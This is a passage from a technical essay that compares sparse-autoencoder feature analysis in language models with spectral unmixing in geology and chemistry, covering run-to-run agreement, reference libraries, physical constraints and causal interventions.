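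Features can therefore differ between seeds for reasons other than rotational ambiguity, and they can also stay the same across seeds when the ambiguity is severe. In the earlier example of "animal" and "dog", the dictionary that merged the two directions was sparser than the true one and reconstructed the activations equally well. Every run that trained successfully would converge to that dictionary and return a "dog" feature 45 degrees from the correct direction.

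### Why agreement is not accuracy

The reason is a standard one in statistics. If $\mathbf{d}$ is the true direction, $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ the estimate from one run, and $\bar{\mathbf{d}}$ the average estimate over many runs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{d}} - \mathbf{d}\|^2 = \|\bar{\mathbf{d}} - \mathbf{d}\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{d}} - \bar{\mathbf{d}}\|^2.$$

Repeating the fit measures only the last term, the scatter around the average, and not the distance between the average and the truth. Feature hedging is a bias that repeated fits would therefore miss. In the SAE with room for one feature, when most animals were dogs, the best direction was 40 degrees away from "animal", and every successful run would find that same wrong direction.

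Choi and colleagues offer the best evidence that agreement is still informative. They tested seven methods on 16 kinds of synthetic data. Methods whose runs agreed more also recovered the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for coefficients. They caution that agreement does not by itself establish recovery. Their data also left out a main source of shared error. Hedging and merging happen when features occur together, and the features in these data occurred independently.

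Agreement between runs can also understate how well an SAE has recovered the true features. Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to learn 80 true ones. It matched the true features closely, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs agreed at only 0.77. With spare features, each run could represent the same thing in several acceptable ways. A method can also raise its agreement score without learning more. On Pythia-160M, one version of Choi and colleagues' method scored 0.84, but 3,191 of its 12,288 features were near-duplicates. The full version had no near-duplicates and scored 0.81.

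### What to report beside a feature

A reappearance rate is worth reporting for any feature that supports an important claim, along with the number of runs and what differed between them. A few runs can be enough to show that a feature is unstable, but showing that it is stable takes many more. If a feature reappears in all four other runs, its true rate could still be as low as 47% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it reappears in all 95 of 95 runs, the lower limit is 97%.

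If several features change from run to run but keep spanning the same few dimensions, the researcher should report the subspace and its dimension instead of the individual directions. This is most informative when the subspace is small. In 768 dimensions, a random direction has only 0.3% of its squared length in a given plane, so finding the same plane twice is strong evidence. A researcher who finds the same 460-dimensional subspace twice learns little about any one feature.

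Neither report would detect an error that every run repeats. Displacement could detect some of these errors, though it seems untried on SAEs. The researcher would turn one feature's decoder direction by a chosen angle, hold it there, and briefly retrain the rest of the dictionary. It would be most useful to turn it towards and away from the features that often occur with it, because those are the most likely sources of mixing. The largest angle that leaves reconstruction and sparsity within tolerance is the feature's margin of error. Pollution researchers base their tolerance on known measurement errors. SAE researchers lack these, but they could use the ordinary variation in reconstruction and sparsity between runs instead.

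For "dog", restoring the true direction requires one more active feature on inputs about dogs. If 1% of tokens are about dogs, L0 rises by 0.01, which would be negligible in an SAE with an L0 of 80. The range from displacement would therefore include the true direction, although no number of restarts would find it. Repeating the procedure for 73,728 features would take far too much compute, but a safety audit might depend on only a few of them.

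## Compare the components with a reference library

Even when an endmember appears in every fit, geologists still have to identify it. They compare it with a reference library, a collection of spectra from known materials. This also helps them detect errors, because an endmember that resembles nothing in the library may be a mixture or an artefact. SAE researchers have no such library, so they usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly.

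### How geologists name an endmember

The simplest method computes the spectral angle between the endmember and every library spectrum, then picks the spectrum with the smallest angle. The angle depends on every wavelength, but most wavelengths carry little information about any one mineral, and a coating or some dry grass can change the whole spectrum.

Clark, Swayze and colleagues (2003), in *Imaging spectroscopy*, describe a more selective system from the US Geological Survey (USGS), called Tetracorder. It compares only diagnostic absorption bands, the dips in a spectrum that particular chemical structures produce. To test a pixel for kaolinite, a clay mineral with a dip near 2.2 micrometres, Tetracorder takes these steps:

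1. It draws a straight line across the top of the dip and divides the spectrum by that line, which removes the overall brightness and slope. It does the same to the library spectrum.
2. It stretches or shrinks the library's dip to the depth of the observed one, because minerals in a mixture have shallower dips than pure samples.
3. It computes the correlation between the two shapes, called the fit.
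4. It repeats this for every library entry with a dip in the same region and chooses the highest fit.

Clark and colleagues added the last step because a threshold on the fit was not enough. For many minerals, a threshold strict enough to exclude lookalikes also missed much of the real mineral. At Cuprite, the Nevada mining district in the standard test image, a map of the kaolinite fit alone showed a response over large areas with no kaolinite. Most of that response disappeared once kaolinite also had to fit better than other minerals.

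The best fit can still be wrong. Shallow water can resemble olivine, an iron-bearing mineral, once brightness and slope are removed, so Tetracorder also checks those two properties. For some minerals, it also requires a dip to be absent. Montmorillonite and muscovite both have a dip near 2.2 micrometres, but only muscovite has another near 2.35, so Tetracorder rejects montmorillonite if the second dip is more than 12% as strong as the first. If every candidate fails, Tetracorder leaves the pixel unnamed.

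To check the names, the researchers collected rocks at seven stations across a hill at Cuprite and identified their minerals by X-ray diffraction, which measures crystal structure. The results supported Tetracorder's choices, including its identification of a small kaolinite outcrop that was nearly impossible to recognise in the field. Some of these choices depended on differences in fit of less than 0.01.

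This makes it hard to set a fixed margin over the second-best match. In one Cuprite spectrum, kaolinite had a fit of 0.996 and halloysite, a very similar clay, had 0.963. A required margin of 0.05 would have left that spectrum unnamed, even though its shape was clearly closer to kaolinite's. The analyst has to base the margin on how much noise and natural variation change the fit.

The rocks also showed that a correctly identified component can be a small part of what is there. At five of the seven stations, the clay or alunite that Tetracorder had identified was a minor constituent, while quartz was a major one. Comparing dips could not detect the quartz because it adds no measurable dips at these wavelengths.

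### What stands behind a library entry

The library is useful because each sample was identified independently of its spectrum. *USGS Digital Spectral Library splib05a* (Clark, Swayze and colleagues, 2003) recommends X-ray diffraction, chemical analysis and microscopy for every mineral. Together with the spectral measurements and documentation, these analyses take about a person-week per entry. The whole library took about 12 person-years, and some samples still lacked the full set of analyses.

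Each spectrum also has a purity grade from "a" to "d", or a question mark if the evidence is insufficient. A spectrum with a low grade can still be usable. One sample of the mineral hypersthene has a "c" because it contains a little tremolite, but the tremolite's dips are narrow and the hypersthene's are broad, so the spectrum is still an excellent reference for an analyst who can ignore the narrow dips.

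Chemists who study organic matter in water use a different kind of library. OpenFluor is an online database of components that other groups have found with PARAFAC, the method for splitting fluorescence measurements described earlier. According to *OpenFluor* (2013), researchers had typically published their spectra only as images or summary tables, which made it extremely difficult to test whether two groups had found the same component. With the database, chemists can compare components by computing the congruence coefficient. The excitation and emission spectra must each meet a threshold, commonly the same 0.95 as in split-half analysis. Verbal descriptions are much less precise. For example, one common component, which resembles decayed plant matter, is defined by peak positions that fit dozens of spectra in the database, but those spectra match one another poorly when compared numerically.

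Most OpenFluor entries are also the output of a decomposition, so creating them didn't require a purified compound. A match with one of these entries therefore shows that a component recurs in other water samples, but it cannot identify the molecule.

Air-quality researchers can measure some pollution sources directly, by sampling the smoke from a chimney or the exhaust in a road tunnel. The US Environmental Protection Agency keeps thousands of the resulting profiles in its SPECIATE database. But emissions change on the way to the monitor, as gases react and form new particles, so a factor may come from a listed source without matching its profile closely.

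### Unmixing with the library itself

Library-based unmixing, the form most similar to an SAE, uses the library during the fit, so every component has a name from the start. It works badly when the library contains near-duplicates.

Suppose two library spectra of unit length are an angle $\theta$ apart, and the analyst estimates both coefficients by ordinary least squares. If $\sigma$ is the standard error that either coefficient would have without the other spectrum in the fit, the standard error of each becomes

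$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sin\theta}.$$

At 4.44 degrees, the smallest spacing in the library of 240 spectra, the error is 13 times as large as $\sigma$. At one degree, it is 57 times as large. But the sum of the two coefficients stays about as accurate as a single coefficient, so the analyst knows how much of the pair is present but not how much of each. This matters a great deal if the two are different minerals, but hardly at all if both are samples of kaolinite, which the analyst can treat as a bundle.

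Spectra that differ only in brightness cause another problem. If one spectrum is exactly twice as bright as another, a coefficient of 0.2 on the brighter one produces the same pixel as 0.4 on the darker one. An L1 penalty is lower for the smaller coefficient, so the fit selects the brighter spectrum whichever material is there.

*SUnAA* (Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues, 2023) tested library methods on a simulated scene of six materials, two of which had spectra that differed almost only in brightness. The conventional methods estimated the abundances poorly. Analysts often prune a library by deleting spectra that are too similar, but here that could delete a material present in the scene.

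Their own method treats each endmember as a weighted average of library spectra, so an endmember can differ from every spectrum in the library. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, its abundance error was still 29% of the size of the abundances in the harder scene, compared with 9% in an easier one. It was the most accurate method in both scenes. The harder scene also had no pure pixels, so the near-duplicates may explain only part of the difference.

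On the Cuprite image, the method's maps of chalcedony and alunite were closer to the geological map than those of the other methods. Its estimated endmembers for chalcedony, alunite and kaolinite had the same shape as the library spectra but a different brightness. The library entries were for the right minerals, but a method that held them fixed could not correct for the difference in brightness.

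### When the library does not suit the scene

A component can differ from its library spectrum in more than brightness. Zhu points out that sensors record the same material differently and cover different wavelengths. The Samson image ends at 889 nanometres, so it cannot show the dips near 2,200 nanometres that separate kaolinite from alunite. Water vapour in the atmosphere also absorbs strongly near 1,400 and 1,900 nanometres, and Clark and colleagues had to place the edges of their diagnostic bands to avoid those regions.

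A laboratory sample is also much smaller and purer than a pixel 18 metres across. One solution is to add entries at the scale of the scene. Version 7 of the library, which the USGS published in 2017, includes spectra of mixtures and of forest plots. The forest spectra were recorded from aircraft because the trees were too tall for field instruments.

Adding entries for mixtures to the library improves identification. In a test by Clark and colleagues, neither pure kaolinite nor pure montmorillonite matched mixtures of the two well, but Tetracorder would have named one of the pure minerals if it had no better option. After they added an entry for an equal mixture, Tetracorder recognised mixtures containing 27% to 82% montmorillonite. One name can also cover a range of compositions. *Mapping advanced argillic alteration at Cuprite, Nevada, using imaging spectroscopy* describes alunite that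 varies from the pure potassium form to fine mixtures of potassium and sodium forms.

A material missing from the library is more dangerous than a poor entry, because the search always returns a nearest match. Tetracorder's option to give no answer helps, but its minimum fit is loose, only 0.5 in the published examples, so a missing mineral with a dip similar to a library entry's could still be misidentified. The researchers added materials as they found them in the field, which made the library nearly complete for the places where they worked, but it may not be complete elsewhere.

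### What could serve as a library for a network

Labelled texts are the most promising candidate for a reference library. The public benchmark sae-probes contains 113 datasets in which every text has a yes-or-no label, such as whether it is in a given language. In sparse probing, a researcher finds the few features that best predict the label, trains a simple classifier on them and tests it on new texts. The new texts are essential because, among many features, some will match the labels by chance. If 73,728 features each switched on at random for half of 100 texts, the best would match about 71 of the labels.

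People or fixed rules assign the labels without looking at the network, so the labels are evidence independent of the SAE. But they describe the text, not how the network represents it. The network may not represent the labelled concept at all, or may represent something that usually accompanies it. A labelled dataset is like a map of where kaolinite occurs, which can confirm that an abundance map is right but does not contain kaolinite's spectrum.

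A probe trained on the original activations helps separate these cases. If it detects the concept much better than any feature does, the activations contain the information but the dictionary has no good feature for it. But the probe must be well designed. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in one comparison, SAE features lost much of their apparent advantage when the researchers gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine information across tokens.

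Written descriptions are the most common candidate for a reference library and the least independent. A language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. A second model uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and the description is scored on how accurate those predictions are. Both the description and its score therefore come from the feature's own activations. This is like describing an unknown mineral and then checking the description against the same mineral. The description may be accurate, but nothing has been compared with a known sample. Descriptions of features from dictionaries with partly random weights also get good scores.

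Features from other models could form a library like OpenFluor. Two models do not share coordinates, so the angle between their decoder directions has no meaning. Researchers have to compare the features' activations instead, for example by correlating them on the same texts. A match is stronger evidence than agreement between two SAEs trained on one model, because it cannot come from a peculiarity of one model's weights. But language models learn from much the same text, so SAEs trained on different models could still merge "animal" and "dog" in the same way.

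### Features named "reasoning"

Labels look least reliable when the concept is abstract. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that researchers might name "reasoning" because they are much more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary web text. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference in activity. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the words or phrases that activate it most into ordinary text, which did not turn the text into reasoning.

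Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features responded. This count was lenient, because Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words, kept the strongest result and included increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large increase, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Even these lower rates make "reasoning" an unsafe name for a feature chosen in this way.

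Ma and colleagues also explain why sparsity might favour such features. A recurring word like "wait" can have one direction, whereas the content of reasoning varies along many. Suppose that the word has a strength of 1 and that the remaining variation has the same total strength, spread over 100 orthogonal directions. Suppose also that the L1 penalty reduces the size of every coefficient by 0.2 and sets smaller ones to zero. The word keeps 0.8 of its strength, or 64% of its squared strength. The other coefficients are typically about 0.1, so most become zero, and only about 1% of their squared strength remains. The example assumes a perfect dictionary, so better training would not remove the effect.

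For features that did not respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues had a language model look for counterexamples. The model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but might still activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning in ways that might not activate it. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it reached at least half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

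A test that rejects every candidate may be too strict. The language model could revise its attempts up to ten times, so even a useful feature with slightly fuzzy boundaries might have failed. Running the same search on a feature with a well-established meaning would show how informative the rejections are. The test also provides little evidence about reasoning spread over many features, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge they did not rule out.

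### One label for many features

A description can be true of a feature without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted repeated labels among 722 features that experts had named by hand in two language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", was given to 101 features. On average, someone who knew only a feature's label would still have to choose among about seven features.

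Some of this repetition is harmless. The 101 features come from 18 different places in the two models, and a concept may well have a feature in each. The experts had also labelled many features from the same area of grammar, and some of their notes included distinctions that the short labels left out, such as "algebra contexts". The ten features labelled "she" are more worrying because they all come from one place in one model. Either the SAE split the concept or the label leaves out what distinguishes the features.

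McCann proposes, but did not run, a test of whether a feature's description predicts the activity of other features equally well. For each feature, the researcher finds neighbours that are active on similar texts. A language model then sees the description and two texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and judges which text fits the description better. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes about 32 times as much computation as an ordinary score. It would give SAE researchers something close to Tetracorder's competition between minerals, though nobody appears to have run it on a large dictionary.

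### Texts that should activate a feature but do not

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at texts that activate it, so they can miss texts that fit the name but don't activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The test uses no written description of the feature, so a bad description cannot cause a low score.

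The study used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features with highly predictive descriptions, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. People compared new texts with the original examples. They found 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate their features indistinguishable from the originals, and 83% of the texts that had activated them. The failures therefore came mostly from the features, not from poor imitations.

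Only 6% of the well-described features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, which is fairly reassuring. But Tian and colleagues had already excluded 79% of the features they sampled, because these were too rare or stopped responding when the researchers shortened the examples. The features an auditor cares about might well be among those excluded.

Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Absorption, which wider dictionaries encourage, could contribute to this. A safety team that used a "harmful request" feature as an alarm would need to know its sensitivity, because a feature that is active only on harmful requests can still miss many of them.

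### Which safeguards transfer

SAE researchers could adopt most of Tetracorder's rules without waiting for a library:

| Safeguard for minerals | Counterpart for a dictionary feature | Ready to use? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a pixel unnamed if no entry fits | Leave a feature unnamed if its description predicts poorly on new texts | Yes |
| Make similar minerals compete | Test the description on texts that separate the feature from its neighbours | Yes, but costly |
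| Reject a mineral if a forbidden dip is present | Reject a label if typical words activate the feature without the concept | Yes, for a suspected cue |
| Grade each sample's purity | Publish precision and sensitivity beside the label | Yes |
| Collect rocks and analyse them by another method | Compare the feature with a component whose identity is known independently | Only in special cases |

The first rule would leave many features unnamed. That would be better than giving each one the best available description, because a reader cannot tell which of those descriptions fit poorly. The grades should depend on the use, as they do for hypersthene.

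The last row is difficult because, to create an entry comparable to a mineral in the USGS library, a researcher would need to know without relying on an SAE that the network contains a component and which direction it lies in. The researcher could get that knowledge by planting a direction in the activations or by training a network to use a chosen one. However, the trained network might differ from the one under study, much as a laboratory sample differs from a hillside.

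The reusable part of an entry would be its texts: examples with and without the concept, examples that contain only its usual cues, and examples of the most similar concepts. The direction would be of little use in another model, which has different coordinates. Researchers could run the same texts through each new model and measure the direction again, just as the USGS can measure the same mineral sample with a new spectrometer.

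At one person-week per entry, documenting 73,728 features would take about 1,400 person-years. A library of 600 concepts would take about 12 person-years, the same as the USGS library of 2003. Most features would match nothing in it, but an auditor may need reliable references for only a few concepts, such as deception or awareness of being tested. These concepts are also the hardest to include in a text without using their usual vocabulary.

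## Use physical constraints, and interventions where physics is missing

Geologists and chemists can catch some errors without a reference library, because some answers are physically impossible. A mineral cannot cover −33% of a pixel, and the minerals in a pixel cannot together cover 190% of it. Most unmixing methods enforce these rules during the fit, which narrows the range of answers. An analyst can instead leave a rule out of the fit and check afterwards whether the result obeys it. A rule enforced during the fit cannot also serve as a check, because the result will obey it even when the endmembers are wrong.

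### Impossible amounts as a warning

Unmixing methods usually enforce the rules that abundances cannot be negative and must add up to one. *Entropic Descent Archetypal Analysis for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Zouaoui, Muhawenayo and colleagues, 2022) computes abundances with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. *Hyperspectral unmixing for Raman spectroscopy via physics-constrained autoencoders* (Georgiev, Fernández-Galiana and colleagues, 2024) builds the same rules into neural networks and tests them on 240 sugar solutions of known composition. Neither method can return a negative abundance, even when the endmembers fit the data badly.

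The table uses the earlier example of materials A and B, with spectra (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), to show what the analyst gives up. It compares least squares without constraints to a fit that enforces both rules. In the first row, the analyst has mistaken the 80% samples for pure materials. In the other rows, the endmembers for A and B are correct, but the pixel contains something else. The last column gives the residual's size as a percentage of the size of the pixel's spectrum.

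| Pixel | Unconstrained A and B | Unconstrained sum | Constrained A and B | Constrained residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure A, with wrong endmembers | 133% and −33% | 100% | 100% and 0% | 25% |
| Half A, half black shadow | 50% and 0% | 50% | 75% and 25% | 78% |
| Snow, (0.95, 0.95) | 95% and 95% | 190% | 50% and 50% | 47% |
| Concrete, (0.5, 0.5) | 50% and 50% | 100% | 50% and 50% | 0% |

In the first three rows, the unconstrained amounts are impossible and hint at the cause. An amount above 100% suggests an endmember that is not pure, and a sum of 50% suggests something dark. The constrained amounts all look reasonable, even though one of them is 25% for a material that is absent. The residual shows that something is wrong but not what, and it is easy to miss when averaged over the whole image. The concrete passes both checks because its spectrum equals an even mixture of A and B, so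 possible amounts don't prove that the endmembers are right.

Noise also produces small negative estimates. If a material is absent and the error of its estimate is typically 2 percentage points, the unconstrained estimate will be negative in about half of the pixels. Setting those values to zero would raise the average estimate to 0.8 points when the true amount is zero. The analyst should therefore look for negative values that are several times larger than the noise or clustered in one part of the image.

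Enforcing the rules is still often worthwhile. On the football field, the sum-to-one rule improved the estimates for four of the five materials. Fitting the data twice, with and without the rules, takes little extra work and gives the analyst the better estimate and the test.

### The chemists' stronger rules

Chemists know more about their mixtures and can add stricter rules. Closure, or mass balance, requires the concentrations at each moment to add up to a known total. Unimodality requires a concentration to have a single peak, as it does for a compound that forms and is then used up. A kinetic constraint requires the concentrations to follow the reaction's rate equations.

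Suppose A turns into B at a rate proportional to the amount of A left, and the chemist records spectra while A falls from 80% to 20%. Each row of the table adds a rule to those above it.

| Rule | Possible share of A in the first spectrum |
|---|---|
| Non-negative, with a sum of one | 65% to 100% |
| Single-peaked profiles | 65% to 100% |
| A decays exponentially towards zero | 71% to 100% |
| The sample was pure A at a known starting time | 80% |

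Unimodality doesn't rule out any solutions here, because A falls steadily in all of them. The exponential law fixes the spectrum of B, since any other choice would add a constant to the share of A. The known starting composition then fixes the spectrum of A.

Sawall, Rahimdoust and colleagues, in *Soft constraints for reducing the intrinsic rotational ambiguity*, found a similarly modest effect in a simulated reaction in which X turns into Y and Y into Z. Under non-negativity alone, the possible concentration profiles formed three regions. Requiring single peaks shrank only one of these, and one of the three regions for the spectra, both to a limited extent.

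A strict constraint can also give wrong answers if its assumption is false. Tauler warns that this happens with closure when the total is not constant, and the same applies to kinetics. If the reaction from A to B stops with 10% of A left, a chemist who assumes that it runs to completion will still get a perfect fit and a unique answer. The first spectrum will come out as 78% A, close to the true 80%, but the last will come out as 11% instead of 20%.

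Even the correct kinetic law can leave two answers. In the simulated reaction of Sawall and colleagues, the first step has a rate constant of 1 and the second 0.5. Swapping the two constants reproduces the data exactly if the chemist also changes the spectrum of Y from $\mathbf{s}_Y$ to

$$\mathbf{s}_Y' = 2\mathbf{s}_Y - \mathbf{s}_X.$$

Y peaks at 50% of the total concentration in the true solution and at 25% in the swapped one. The swapped solution's spectrum for Y is negative at any wavelength where X absorbs more than twice as strongly as Y. A chemist who enforced the kinetics but allowed negative spectra in the fit could often reject the wrong order by finding such a wavelength.

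Chemists usually combine several constraints and then measure the remaining ambiguity. For the titration in *A chemometric study in the area of feasible solution*, a mass balance did not give a unique answer, so the chemists added known pure spectra and fluorescence measurements. *Study of Chemical Intermediates by Means of ATR-IR Spectroscopy* notes that a fit that includes a kinetic model can still be ambiguous, and uses MCR-BANDS to measure the ambiguity. *Evaluation of the ambiguity in second-order analytical calibration* (Olivieri, 2022) recommends applying every chemically sensible constraint and reporting the remaining uncertainty alongside the usual statistics.

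### What is physical about an activation

SAEs have almost no constraints of this kind. Their coefficients are non-negative because developers choose encoders that cannot produce negative numbers. The coefficients don't have to add up to a fixed total, and the entries of a decoder direction can have either sign.

Non-negativity may be the wrong choice for some features. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the image model DINOv2, found pairs of features that point in opposite directions. One direction with a signed coefficient could represent such a pair, but an SAE needs two features. A negative coefficient could therefore be meaningful, unlike a negative area.

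The residual stream does obey one exact balance. It equals the token's initial representation plus everything that earlier layers have added. But this balance holds along every direction, including random ones, so it cannot help a researcher tell a real feature from an arbitrary direction.

Two other parts of a transformer have more structure than the residual stream. In an MLP layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the space of neurons would change the computation. Each neuron therefore has a fixed identity, a little like a wavelength, which a coordinate of the residual stream lacks. In an attention head, the attention weights are non-negative and sum to one, like abundances. Researchers have tried to use both kinds of structure.

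### Features built from groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, apply semi-nonnegative matrix factorization to MLP neurons. They collect the neuron activations for many tokens in a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ and approximate it as

$$\mathbf{A} \approx \mathbf{Z}\mathbf{Y}, \qquad \mathbf{Y} \ge 0.$$

Each column of $\mathbf{Z}$ is a feature, a weighted group of neurons, and $\mathbf{Y}$ holds the amount of each feature at each token. The weights in $\mathbf{Z}$ can be negative because neuron activations often are. The method keeps each group small by retaining only its largest weights.

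With 100 features per layer, more than three-quarters responded more strongly to sentences that expressed their description than to neutral sentences. They did about as well on this test as features from large public SAEs, and better than features from SAEs of the same size trained on the same data. They were also better for steering than public SAE features or directions computed from labelled examples.

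For the steering test, Shafran and colleagues had the model continue the words "I think that" while they added a feature at seven strengths, with both positive and negative signs. A language model graded the continuations, and they kept the best combination of strength and sign for each feature. They tried both signs because some features suppress a concept instead of promoting it. So a non-negative coefficient doesn't guarantee that a feature adds its concept to the output.

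Non-negative coefficients also cannot make the features unique. As with "animal" and "dog", a researcher could replace one feature with its difference from another and adjust the coefficients to match, and they would stay non-negative whatever the data. The preference for small groups of neurons can often, but not always, exclude this alternative. Shafran and colleagues found that the features for the days of the week share a core of neurons and differ in a few others. If "Monday" and "Tuesday" had ten neurons in common, with equal weights, and three each of their own, the difference between them would need six neurons instead of thirteen, so sparsity would favour the wrong feature.

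### Directions made from real activations

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) instead requires each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Each direction therefore lies in the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every activation. Zouaoui and colleagues use the same rule for endmembers, and both methods build on archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994.

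Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would take too much computation, so Fel and colleagues first reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of $\mathbf{C}$. The dictionary is then

$$\mathbf{D} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{C} + \mathbf{\Lambda}.$$

Here each row of $\mathbf{W}$ holds the averaging weights for one feature, and $\mathbf{\Lambda}$ is a small correction that lets the feature move slightly outside the hull. The correction is needed because the cluster centres leave out the most extreme activations. The table compares this relaxed version with a TopK SAE on DINOv2. Both have 2,000 features.

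| Measure | TopK | Relaxed archetypal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Average cosine between matched features from different runs | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Distance of the features from real activations | 0.551 | 0.060 |
| Coherence, usually the highest cosine between two features of one dictionary | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The improvement in stability is large, but Brzozowski and Chung's criticism applies to it, because the runs they examined started from identical dictionaries. Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode also starts each feature at a cluster centre, without any randomness. The third row, distance to real activations, isn't independent evidence either, because the archetypal SAE is constrained to keep its features near the data. The distance is a useful test of an ordinary SAE, which has no such constraint. The archetypal SAE's higher coherence is a drawback, since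 a cosine of 0.97 means that at least two features are nearly identical.

The hull may also restrict an SAE much less than it restricts unmixing. In the example of A and B, abundances sum to one and the hull ends at the 80% samples, so the method could never reach the true spectrum of A. SAE coefficients have no fixed sum, so only the direction of a feature matters. Fel and colleagues standardised their activations first. If that included subtracting the average, as it normally does, zero lies inside the hull, and so does a sufficiently short vector in any direction. Training can compensate for the short vector with a larger coefficient. The constraint would then rule out no direction, so the stability would have to come from the starting point and how training proceeds.

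Other tests give better support for the method. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether some feature could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs were right about 94% to 96% of the time, compared with 81% to 83% for TopK. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with nine possible objects and 80% with twenty. Against that baseline, the TopK result looks poor and the improvement substantial.

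In another test, Fel and colleagues measured how closely dictionary features matched the directions that an image classifier uses for its classes. With 32,000 features for the model ConvNeXt, the best archetypal version averaged 0.56, compared with 0.17 for TopK. But the result depended on the size of the correction, and with 512 features, two of the relaxed versions scored below TopK.

### Attention as a mixing process

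Attention provides a sum-to-one rule that nobody had to assume. An attention head computes a value vector for each token and outputs a weighted average of them. Since the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the output lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, like a pixel inside its simplex. The layer then transforms and adds the outputs of its heads:

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} \alpha_{h,i}\,\mathbf{W}_h\mathbf{v}_{h,i}, \qquad \alpha_{h,i} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{h,i} = 1 \text{ for each head}.$$

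The Minkowski sum of several hulls is the set of all points made by adding one point from each hull. *Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that activations as a whole form such a sum, and calls this the Minkowski representation hypothesis. An activation for part of a rabbit might be the sum of one point from a hull of animal types, another from a hull of positions in the image and a third from a hull of depths. A concept would then be a corner or region of a hull rather than a direction.

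The paper describes its evidence as preliminary. Straight lines between two activations quickly leave the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stay inside it. Mixtures of ten corner points per image also reconstructed activations better than an SAE. But this comparison favours the mixtures, because their points are chosen separately for each image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images.

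The formula for attention does not establish the hypothesis either. The hypothesis requires corners that recur across inputs, just as the endmembers in a scene stay the same while their abundances change. Softmax weights do not guarantee this, because the corners in attention are value vectors, which depend on the input. An activation in the residual stream also contains contributions from MLP layers.

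If the hypothesis is right, activations from one layer cannot reveal the separate hulls. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of three line segments, but also of two triangles. One researcher could therefore report three concepts with two extremes each, while another could report two concepts with three extremes each from the same data. *Into the Rabbit Hull* recommends using the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers to choose between such answers. This would be an unusual advantage over unmixing, because the researcher can read each head's exact weights, whereas a geologist has to estimate the abundances.

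### Removing, replacing and adding a component

The larger advantage is that researchers can change a component and see what the network does. For a feature with direction $\mathbf{d}$ and coefficient $z$, there are three common interventions:

- Ablation removes the feature: $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - z\mathbf{d}$. Some researchers set the coefficient to its average instead of zero.
- Patching gives the feature the coefficient $z'$ that it has on another input: $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (z' - z)\mathbf{d}$.
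- Steering pushes the activation along the direction by a chosen amount: $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{d}$.

The rest of the network then runs as usual. Barez and colleagues recommend checking three properties of a component. It is necessary for a behaviour if removing it disrupts the behaviour, sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is replaced, and specific if other behaviours stay the same.

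Interventions can distinguish dictionaries that fit the data equally well, such as the three for "animal" and "dog". Suppose a researcher removes the "dog" feature on an input about a dog. With the true dictionary, "animal" stays at its normal strength of 1. With the dictionary in which "dog" contains some of the opposite of "animal", "animal" rises to 2. With the dictionary that merges the two directions, removing "dog" removes "animal" as well. The researcher could detect the difference by asking the model after each removal whether the text mentions an animal.

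*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a benchmark. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. To test whether some features represent a city's continent, a researcher gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and patches in the values that those features have in a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same patch should leave the answer "French" unchanged when the prompt is "People in Paris speak".

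The first kind of success gives the Cause score and the second the Isolation score. The overall score, called Disentangle, is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}).$$

Replacing the entire activation could change every answer, which would give a Cause score near 1 and an Isolation score near 0. Leaving the activation unchanged would reverse the two scores. The average would be about 0.5 in both cases, so it has to be well above that to be informative. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes part of RAVEL, confirms that swapping the whole activation fails, because the other attributes must stay the same.

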